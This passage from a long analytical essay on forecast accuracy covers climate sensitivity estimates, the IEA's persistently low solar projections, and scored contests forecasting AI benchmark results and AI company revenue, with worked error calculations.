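Their data also show that a model's past performance is limited evidence for its forecasts. Among the 31 models, a high-resolution French one warmed by 0.84°C over the period and a Norwegian one by 0.83°C, so this test barely separates them. But their transient responses are 2.48°C and 1.33°C respectively, so they forecast very different warming for the same emissions. Boardman and colleagues find that most of the uncertainty in their estimate comes from this kind of scatter between models, not from thermometer errors.

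*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports that a group at ETH Zurich led by Gergana Gyuleva reached a much higher figure. The group found that natural variability had held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the years earlier studies had used to grade the models. Models with the correct response would have looked too warm over that period, so those studies would have given them too little weight. The group filtered out the variability and added a second test of how well each model reproduces satellite measurements since 2001 of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Models that did well on both tests gave a transient response of 2.25°C, with a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C, which means 25% more warming than the IPCC estimates for the same emissions.

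Gyuleva told Aris that the results need confirmation from other sources, though the headline and opening of his article treat the matter as settled. Of the outside scientists he quotes, Steven Sherwood called the conclusion plausible, while Drew Shindell welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good way to judge models. The unlucky choice of years probably can't explain the whole difference, because Boardman and colleagues used a longer period that ends with two very warm years and still got 1.81°C. Much of the gap must therefore come from the satellite test, or from natural variations that last longer than the eleven years over which they averaged. It would be premature to replace 1.8°C with 2.25°C, but the upper half of the IPCC's range deserves more weight than it did in 2021.

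The recent record years are weaker evidence than they seem. Mann and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 2022 and then simulated 40,000 alternative temperature histories through 2024. In about 12% of them, 2024 was warmer than it actually was. The comparable figure was 14% for the 2016 record and about 2.5% for the 1998 record, the only outlier of the three. Natural variations also persist for a year or two, so the 2023 and 2024 records count as little more than one surprise. However, Mann and colleagues estimated natural variability from past differences between observations and scaled models, so any past model errors widen the simulated range and make a new record seem less surprising.

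Mann and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that called the 2023–2024 jump in sea surface temperature a one-in-512-year event. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because one is the probability of such a large rise in ocean temperature and the other is the probability of such a high global temperature in a given year. Mann and colleagues also criticise how the earlier study separated natural variation from the warming trend.

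Hansen, who wrote the 1988 scenarios, now believes the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* puts equilibrium sensitivity at 4 to 5°C and argues that the IPCC underestimated how much aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, cooled the planet between 1970 and 2005. If aerosols hid more of the warming, the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. Boardman and colleagues acknowledge that a sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can produce the same past temperatures as a less sensitive model with weak cooling. Estimates of the present aerosol effect run from −0.6 to −1.6 watts per square metre. Conditional evaluation needs the actual inputs, and nobody knows the aerosol inputs well enough to say which kind of model is right.

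## The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The emissions paths that climate models take as inputs come from models of the energy system, which have a forecasting record of their own. The best-known of these forecasts appear in the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes every autumn. The agency models world energy under several scenarios, each with different assumptions about policy. The central scenario, called the New Policies Scenario until 2018 and now the Stated Policies Scenario, includes policies already in force and announced ones that the agency expects governments to carry out. For most of this century, the scenario's figures for solar power were far too low.

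### What the Outlooks projected

Solar capacity is the power that panels deliver in full sun, usually given in gigawatts (GW). Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, report that the central scenario of the 2015 Outlook projected 1,405 GW worldwide in 2050. The world had 1,610 GW by 2023.

The agency's projections of yearly additions were also too low. Early in 2016, it expected the world to add about 50 GW a year, according to ScienceAlert. In the central scenario of its 2018 Outlook, additions declined to 90 GW a year by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The agency counted 605 GW of additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which is almost seven times the figure it projected for 2035.

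Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made this record famous with a chart that shows actual additions as a steeply rising line, with a nearly flat line branching off for each Outlook. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes an early version covering 13 editions. According to Hoekstra, every Outlook since 2002 had assumed solar "would hardly grow or even contract".

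These misses are far from independent, because successive editions cover many of the same years. But the agency saw how each edition's projections had turned out before it published the next. One unexpected boom could explain why a few editions were too low at the same time, but not why new editions still projected flat additions after a decade of growth, so the method itself must have been biased low.

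Not all of the agency's projections were too low. In their 2025 study *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were much too low. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, drew on the same data and found that some projections for coal were too high. The Outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, but by 2010 the agency had substantially reduced the increase it projected.

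This pattern rules out general pessimism about growth as the cause. It also differs from the error in the climate scenarios, where assuming too much economic growth pushed up the whole emissions path. One likely reason for the contrast is that energy demand rises in nearly a straight line, so forecasters do well if they expect next year's increase to resemble last year's. The same assumption works badly for solar additions, which grew by a large percentage most years. Solar was also too small a part of world energy for a large error in its forecast to noticeably change the total. Even in 2025, it supplied only a little over 8% of electricity.

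### Changing the level but not the growth rate

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, examined the flat lines in Hoekstra's chart. Each year the agency raised the starting point for solar additions to match the latest data, but it hardly changed their projected growth rate after that.

Suppose additions start at 100 GW and grow by 30% a year. Each year, two forecasters predict additions three years ahead, and both reset their starting point to the latest figure. Both begin by expecting no growth. The first never changes that expectation. The second moves his expected growth rate halfway towards the observed 30% each year, so it rises from zero to 15%, 22.5% and 26.25%.

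| Year of forecast | Additions that year (GW) | Additions three years later (GW) | Forecast, level revised only | Forecast, level and growth rate revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 220 | 100 (54% too low) | 100 (54% too low) |
| 1 | 130 | 286 | 130 (54% too low) | 198 (31% too low) |
| 2 | 169 | 371 | 169 (54% too low) | 311 (16% too low) |
| 3 | 220 | 483 | 220 (54% too low) | 442 (8% too low) |

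The first forecaster raises her forecast by 30% every year but never gets closer. Measured in gigawatts, her errors more than double, from 120 to 263. Anyone who judged her by the size of her revisions would wrongly conclude that she was learning quickly.

Revising the growth rate is also risky. If growth had stopped after year 3, additions would have stayed at 220 GW, so the second forecaster's last prediction would have been twice the outcome and the first forecaster's would have been exactly right.

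Revisions can also reveal a lean before any outcome is known. Let F₁ be this year's forecast of solar capacity in 2050 and F₂ next year's forecast of the same thing. If both are averages over everything the forecaster thinks possible, then she should expect

average of (F₂ − F₁) = 0.

A forecaster who expects to raise her forecast next year already has a reason to raise it now. Single revisions can be large, but a long run of them in one direction suggests that she is responding to evidence too slowly. The agency's projection of solar capacity in 2050 rose from 1,405 GW in the 2015 Outlook to more than 16,000 GW in the 2024 edition, about three and a half doublings in nine years. It rose by about 30% in the last of those years. The agency also raised its projections for batteries. In 2022 it expected 1,296 GW of storage by 2050, and two years later it expected 1,630 GW by 2030.

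### Why the lines were flat

Some of the agency's cost figures were out of date when it published them. According to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015), the Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign organisation, complained that solar investment costs in 2015 were already at the level that year's Outlook assumed for 2025 to 2040. Borrowing costs also affected the projections, because the owner of a solar farm pays for nearly everything at the start. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reported that the agency updated its assumptions about borrowing costs in 2020, which raised its projections significantly.

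Other modellers also overestimated costs. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, collected cost assumptions for solar power, wind power and batteries from 40 studies and found that they were too high. The agency's agreement with its peers was therefore weak evidence that its cost assumptions were right.

Koomey thought the flat lines were inconsistent with what people know about mass-produced goods. Their cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a relationship called an experience curve. If L is the fall per doubling, and cumulative production grows from X₀ to X₁, then

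new cost = old cost × (1 − L)^d, where d = log₂(X₁/X₀).

For solar panels, L has been 20% to 25%. The world had roughly 500 GW at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades, about what the Outlooks of that time projected, would bring the total to 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, enough to cut costs by 40% to 49%. The flat line therefore implied that annual sales would not rise even with panels at little more than half the price.

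Koomey suggested that the model might contain limits on how much solar power a grid can absorb. In the 1990s, he and colleagues had examined the US government's main energy model and, as he recalled, found three layers of arbitrary limits that held back wind power even under a high carbon tax. He had no direct evidence of such limits in the IEA's model, and he could not see why they would take effect as soon as each projection began. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer say the model includes only large grid batteries, leaving out home batteries and electric cars that could feed power back to the grid. Additional solar panels are less useful in a model with too little storage.

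Real grids do have limits, but nobody has estimated them well. *Predicting Solar*, a November 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, fitted S-shaped growth curves across countries to find the share of electricity at which solar power levels off. The estimated ceiling was 6% with data up to 2015, 9% with data up to 2020, and 22% with the latest data. Each time, the leading country had already passed the estimated ceiling. Adding such ceilings to past ten-year forecasts would have made their errors four to seven times larger.

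The agency's treatment of policy may also help explain the errors. Koomey compared three scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 Outlooks, which differed in how long existing policies lasted and whether governments added stronger ones. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies when they expired almost doubled yearly solar additions by 2040, and stronger policies roughly doubled them again. He concluded that the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one. Even on that view, the flat projection is odd, because if policy had produced years of rapid growth, keeping the same policies should have produced more.

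Outdated costs were probably the smaller part of the problem. The agency has updated its costs several times, and each update raised the level of its projections but left the lines nearly flat. This suggests that the main cause was the model's limits on growth or its treatment of policy, although an outsider cannot separate their effects without running the model.

### The defence that a scenario is not a forecast

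The agency replies that its scenarios were never predictions. The 2024 Outlook stated that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast", and the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* repeats the point for the 2025 edition. In the terms used earlier, the Stated Policies Scenario is a projection. Governments adopted many new policies after 2015, so a gap between the 2015 scenario and the outcome does not by itself show that the model was wrong.

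That is a reasonable principle, but a projection that no outcome could contradict would be useless for planning. The fairest test would be a conditional evaluation that reran the 2015 model with the policies governments later adopted. The published figures allow only rougher tests.

If a model is sound, a scenario with stronger policies than the real ones should show at least as much solar power as the world built. By Koomey's comparison, annual solar additions in the 2018 Outlook's strong-policy scenario reached roughly 200 GW by 2040, about twice those in the central scenario. The world added three times that in 2025. The 2022 Outlook included a scenario in which the world cuts its net emissions to zero by 2050, which would take far stronger policies than governments have adopted. Solar additions in that scenario peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The industry association SolarPower Europe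 counted 664 GW of additions in 2025, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity 2025 exceeds 3TW cumulative capacity*. The agency's own figure for 2025 is 605 GW, not far below the scenario's peak.

This comparison has a weakness, because a net-zero scenario is one route to a target and can include less solar power by relying more on another technology. Pielke notes that nuclear power has fallen short of every such scenario since 2010. Some of solar's excess may therefore have made up for shortfalls in nuclear power, and in hydrogen and carbon capture, about which forecasters have also been too optimistic. Still, the model projected too little solar power both with and without strong climate policies, so its policy assumptions do not excuse the error.

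Costs provide another test. If solar in 2015 already cost as little as a scenario assumed for 2025, later laws did not cause that error. The first year after publication is also informative, because governments can seldom change policy enough in a few months to double a market. An assessor could therefore count a scenario as a miss if it is wrong in its first year or two, if its cost inputs are wrong on the day of publication, or if the outcome exceeds the agency's own scenarios with stronger policies. At least the last two conditions hold for the solar projections.

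The agency has conceded that additions can change while policy stays fixed. In 2025, under pressure from the US government, it brought back a Current Policies Scenario that includes only measures already in law. *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025) quotes the agency's warning against calling this scenario "business as usual". The agency said that for technologies already spreading fast, business as usual would mean that the current process of change continues and in some cases speeds up. The same argument applies to the flat lines in the old central scenarios.

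Many readers treat the agency's central scenario as a forecast, even though the agency does not call it one. Someone deciding how much grid to build needs an accurate number, just as an engineer designing drains needed one from Hansen's Scenario B, and the agency's number was too low. The agency also publishes forecasts in a separate annual report, *Renewables*, and it cannot defend those by saying they are only scenarios. Cremieux compared past IEA estimates with a rule that combines the year's data so far with a simple trend. The rule had half the agency's error, though it still missed by about 21% on average. Some of its advantage may come from using data that arrived after the agency finished its report.

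### Experts against simple models

Researchers have tested two methods that a forecaster who doubted the Outlooks could have used instead. They tested them on costs, which are easier to compare across technologies than installations. One method is expert elicitation, in which specialists give a central estimate and a range for a future cost. The other is a statistical model that extends past cost trends, using either an experience curve or a constant percentage fall each year.

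Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They collected past expert forecasts, generated model forecasts using only data from before various past years, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the models' medians were closer to the outcomes and their ranges contained the outcomes much more often. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, though the models did so by less.

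The range matters as much as the median here, and simple models have a clear way to calculate it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls by a fixed amount each year plus an independent surprise of variance σ². Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and then forecasts τ years ahead. The surprises in those τ years add a variance of τσ². The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster applies it τ times, it adds τ²σ²/m. The total is

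variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 20σ², twice what the future surprises alone would give. A forecaster who ignores the uncertainty in the trend will state ranges that are too narrow. The paper tested a version of this method in which surprises carry over from one year to the next. It described the errors well on past data for 53 technologies.

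The experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, often gives nearly the same forecast as a steady yearly fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the curve on 51 products and technologies and explained why. If cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so cost also falls by a fixed percentage each year. In that case, past data cannot show which relationship is the true one. The two forecasts differ when growth in production slows, as the Outlooks projected for solar power.

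Way and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to the energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They also gathered 2,905 projections, made with other models, of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, compared with an actual fall of 80%. Many of the projections share models and assumptions, but it is still striking that all of them were too low. Using their own cost forecasts, Way and colleagues concluded that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels.

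That conclusion depends on more than the cost data. An experience curve gives the cost for a given amount of production, so forecasting cost still requires forecasting production, which the Outlooks got wrong. Cheaper panels also sell better, so lower costs can cause higher production as well as result from it. Technologies with long price records tend to be ones that succeeded, which may make steady improvement look more common than it is.

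The curve's formula also leaves some choices to the forecaster. *The structure of technological learning* studied electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, and found that reasonable versions of the curve gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. One such choice is whether to assume that experience from production in China lowers costs at a factory in Europe.

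A new technology has hardly any record to extrapolate from. The geothermal paper describes a compromise by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site, instead of asking about its future cost. They then used past data to turn the answers into learning rates. The results suggest that experts are better at describing a technology than at predicting its price, since 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and solar plants that concentrate sunlight overlapped with actual costs.

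### The dip of 2026

In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast for renewable power to 2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* attributes the reduction mainly to policy changes in the United States, which was ending tax incentives early, and China, which was replacing fixed prices for renewable power with auctions. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reported that the agency expected solar additions of almost 600 GW in 2025 and just over 500 GW in 2026.

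Both forecasts look accurate so far. The forecast for 2025 was about 1% below the agency's later count, though most of the year was over when it appeared. The forecast for 2026 is a better test. Chinese developers had rushed to connect projects before the pricing change, and in the first nine months of 2026 China connected 111 GW, 54% less than in the same months of 2025. Cremieux uses this to estimate a world total of about 515 GW for the year.

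| Forecast of solar additions in 2026 | GW | Compared with the estimate of 515 GW |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, October 2025 | over 500 | close |
| IEA, November 2026 | 547 | 6% too high |
| No change from 2025, by Cremieux's count | 634 | 23% too high |
| Simple trend rule, calculated by Cremieux | 772 | 50% too high |

For once the trend rule gave the worst forecast and the agency's was among the best. This is also evidence for the agency's view that policy matters a great deal, because one change in Chinese pricing interrupted two decades of growth. The industry foresaw only part of the drop. In June, SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026* (2026) forecast that the world market would shrink by 8% and China's by 24%.

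Estimates of solar capacity added in 2025 range from the agency's 605 GW to SolarPower Europe's 664 GW, a spread of almost 10%, with Cremieux's 634 GW in between. Official statistics also miss some panels. Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026) reports that Africa imported about 26 GW of panels in 2025 but recorded only about 10 GW of installations. Some of the remaining 16 GW sat in warehouses or went to other countries. Even if all 16 GW had been installed, the world total would rise by less than 3%, which matters for scoring a one-year forecast but not for judging the older Outlooks.

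The agency has again reset the level of its solar forecasts, and over longer periods it still keeps the yearly increase nearly constant. *Renewables 2026* forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, about the same as in 2025. By Cremieux's reading, the 2026 Outlook, published in November, continues at about 600 GW a year until 2040. Under stated policies, solar output rises from 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 9,381 in 2035 (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*). That is an average increase of 666 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 600 in 2025.

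A forecast of flat annual additions is easier to defend now than it was in 2015. China accounted for more than 60% of new renewable capacity in 2025, and the agency expects China's share to average 53% to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). Strong growth elsewhere could therefore partly offset weaker growth in China. SolarPower Europe, which has an incentive to be optimistic, cut its projection of world capacity in 2030 from 7,100 to 6,600 GW. That still implies additions of around 700 GW a year. Cremieux's model gives additions of 780 to 940 GW in 2030, with a one-in-five chance of 600 GW or less. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, but additions would now have to nearly double from the 2026 estimate to reach that level.

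The agency's latest short-term forecasts are therefore no longer too low, and may even turn out slightly high for 2026. Two years are too few to show that the bias has reversed, and they are not independent, because the rush in China moved installations from one year into the other. The long-term scenarios are probably still too low, because they assume that cheaper panels and batteries will increase demand only a little. If additions recover to 700 GW or more by the end of the decade, the old pattern of underestimation will have continued despite the dip.

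## Benchmark forecasting contests from 2019 to 2025

Unlike the solar projections, which came from one agency and one family of models, most forecasts of AI benchmarks come from contests in which dozens or hundreds of people answer the same questions and say how confident they are. Three contests now have enough results to score, and their errors do not all run in the same direction. Much of the difference comes from the organisers' choice of questions.

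### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so we can measure how unlikely they thought the actual scores were as well as how far they missed.

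Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, measures how often a system still recognises a picture that an adversary has altered to cause a mistake.

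| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals were calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside would be

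1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052,

or about 5%. The true chance is higher, because both surprises came from the same source, a run of better-trained language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record in March 2022, and Google's Minerva set the MATH record three months later.

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Until then the MATH record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high, and the contest would have had two errors in each direction. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the pace of progress, since they expected only 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. When progress comes in jumps, the sign of an error on a fixed date can depend on luck. The date when a score arrives is a steadier measure, and the forecasters expected Minerva's score nearly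 three years later than it arrived.

Errors in percentage points can also be larger in one direction than in the other. Because a record score cannot fall, the forecast for MATH could have been at most about 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. The four errors average +11.6 points, mostly because of MATH. The outcome percentiles do not have this asymmetry, and they show that the surprises were MATH and MMLU.

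Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. The prize pool was $5,000 for each benchmark, spread over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also capped the width of the distributions people could enter, so some intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted.

Neither excuse explains the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions for the contest, had not reached the cap on that question. He thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have given his distribution any shape. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool without the cap. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The cap is a better excuse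 for the error on MMLU. Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought that result inside his 90% interval.

The crowd still came closer to the actual result than Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts. When they came in, he was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he wrote that he would have predicted less. He had not registered a specific number, so nobody can score him for 2022.

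### Better forecasts in the second year

Steinhardt (2022) published his median forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, after an hour-long exercise with his research group. He scored them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

| Benchmark | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Result, June 2023 | Outcome percentile for Steinhardt |
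|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% | 41st |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 66th |

Steinhardt's errors were small, with one forecast too high and the other too low. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on both benchmarks. The MATH result fell within their range, and Steinhardt thought they beat him on that benchmark because their distribution was narrower. But the MMLU result was far outside their range, as it had been the year before.

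The MMLU error was avoidable with information that was already public. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would therefore gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

which would take the record to 74.2%. Steinhardt put the chance that a company would train such a model within the year at about 65%. Hypermind's median was below 74.2%, so its forecasters expected less progress in a year than existing methods could already deliver. Steinhardt then added 5 points for further improvements, which gave 79%. As a check, he extended the past trend of 1.2 points a month at three-quarters of its speed, which gave 85%. He settled between the two and allowed for an 18% chance that nobody would publish a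 record-setting language model at all.

For MATH he combined a similar list of possible improvements with a slowed-down trend, and both gave about 71%. He noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. After seeing the Metaculus crowd at 74%, he raised his median only slightly, from 71% to 73%. The actual result was 69.6%, closer to his first number. One question is too little evidence to tell whether such corrections help, but it shows that a forecaster who has just been far too low can overshoot with even a modest one.

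Steinhardt also graded his reasons, which few forecasters do. By his rough estimate, the gain on MATH broke down as follows:

- 8 points from training the model on correct step-by-step solutions that it had written itself
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2 points from more training data overall
- minus 1 point from less training on mathematics than Minerva had received

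He had foreseen most of these, but had forgotten that new models would train on more data and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect. He had also expected gains from a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem. Researchers found one that added about 10 points, but it used data the contest's rules did not allow. He called his reasoning "good but not great".

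This is a useful check on a nearly correct forecast, because errors can cancel out, as they did in Mitchell's 1970 climate projection. But the breakdown is partly guesswork here, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4, the model behind both new records. Steinhardt was also grading himself, on a question where he had reserved the right to settle unclear results.

It is less clear why Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again. In the comments under Steinhardt's review, one participant suggested that the traders there were less informed and that the interface anchored them by displaying the current record. He also asked whether some of the forecasts were a year old and had never been updated. He had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. If the people who know most about coming results are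 not allowed to use that knowledge, a crowd forecast will tend to lag behind what the laboratories know.

In his first review, Steinhardt guessed that AI researchers would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. By 2023 he had changed his mind and ranked the AI specialists from the 2022 tournament above both its superforecasters and Hypermind. He suspected that his first impression came from hallway remarks, and that the same people forecast better when they have to write down a number. An assessor who counts casual remarks as forecasts may therefore record a larger bias than the experts would show in a contest.

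### The Metaculus tournament

Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks, and his second review covered two of them. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with 111 questions on AI progress. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated where each outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. He reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

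Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. The percentiles were spread evenly enough that a standard test could not distinguish them from those of a calibrated forecaster. But the questions fell into four groups, and the errors differed between them:

| Type of question | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language test | Progress faster than forecast |
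| Computing power | Total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Progress slower than forecast |
| Publications | Number of new papers in one area of machine learning | Progress slower than forecast |
| Economic measures | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly slower, but consistent with no bias |

The clean overall result was therefore an average of opposite errors, and it depended on the mix of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that benchmark results fall on average at a crowd's 65th percentile and everything else at its 40th. If 40% of the questions are about benchmarks, the overall average is

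0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50,

and the crowd looks unbiased. If 80% are about benchmarks, the average is 60, and the same people seem to expect too little.

Prieto noted that the pattern is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. He also doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI. Most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers mainly use. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. So although an overestimate of supercomputer capacity is an error, it is weak evidence that the forecaster overestimates the pace of AI progress.

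The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus uses a version of the log score on which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets 0. The average score in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. About 30% of the forecasts scored below 0. When the crowd expected too much, it was often far off, with more outcomes falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. Accuracy did not vary noticeably with how far ahead people were forecasting or how many took part.

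Metaculus had run a smaller series on AI in late 2019 and early 2020 with its top forecasters and some AI safety researchers. Prieto again found no bias in its 34 settled questions, but there were too few questions to break down by type.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most recent of the three contests had its deadline at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) described the questions and early results in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the final results.

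AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench uses open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from software projects, Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. Another question was about the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and one was about the share of Americans who would name advances in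 technology as the country's most important problem.

| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
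| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven results were above the forecast and two were below. An unbiased forecaster with independent errors would get a split at least this uneven 45% of the time, so the split is no clear evidence of bias. The five forecasts that were too low include the two most accurate, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which were almost exactly right.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 percentage points too high and the forecast for OSWorld was 13 points too low, but the two errors are about equally large when measured in odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems unsolved. Each further point is harder to gain near the top of a benchmark, because only the hardest problems remain, and comparing odds is one way to allow for this. The SWE-bench Verified forecast implied odds of 7.3 and the result gave 4.2, so the forecast was too high by a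 factor of 1.7. On OSWorld, the forecast implied odds of 1.5 and the result gave 2.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes the same problem at low scores. He had failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect too little progress on a benchmark where scores have just begun to rise, and may expect too much on one where they are near the maximum. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was slightly higher than the 87% of its problems that had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's tests.

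#### Wrong starting points

Some of the largest misses began with figures the organisers supplied. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Their revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but by the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion.

For revenue, one can make a rough conditional evaluation, like the one that replaced the emissions in Hansen's scenario. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 16/4.7 = 3.4. Applying the same growth to the correct starting point gives

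3.4 × $6.4 billion = $21.8 billion.

The forecast was 47% below the result, and correcting for the outdated figure leaves it 28% below. Measured in doublings, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the error. This assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they saw by the growth they expected, which the few written explanations support but do not prove. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had expected it to double or triple.

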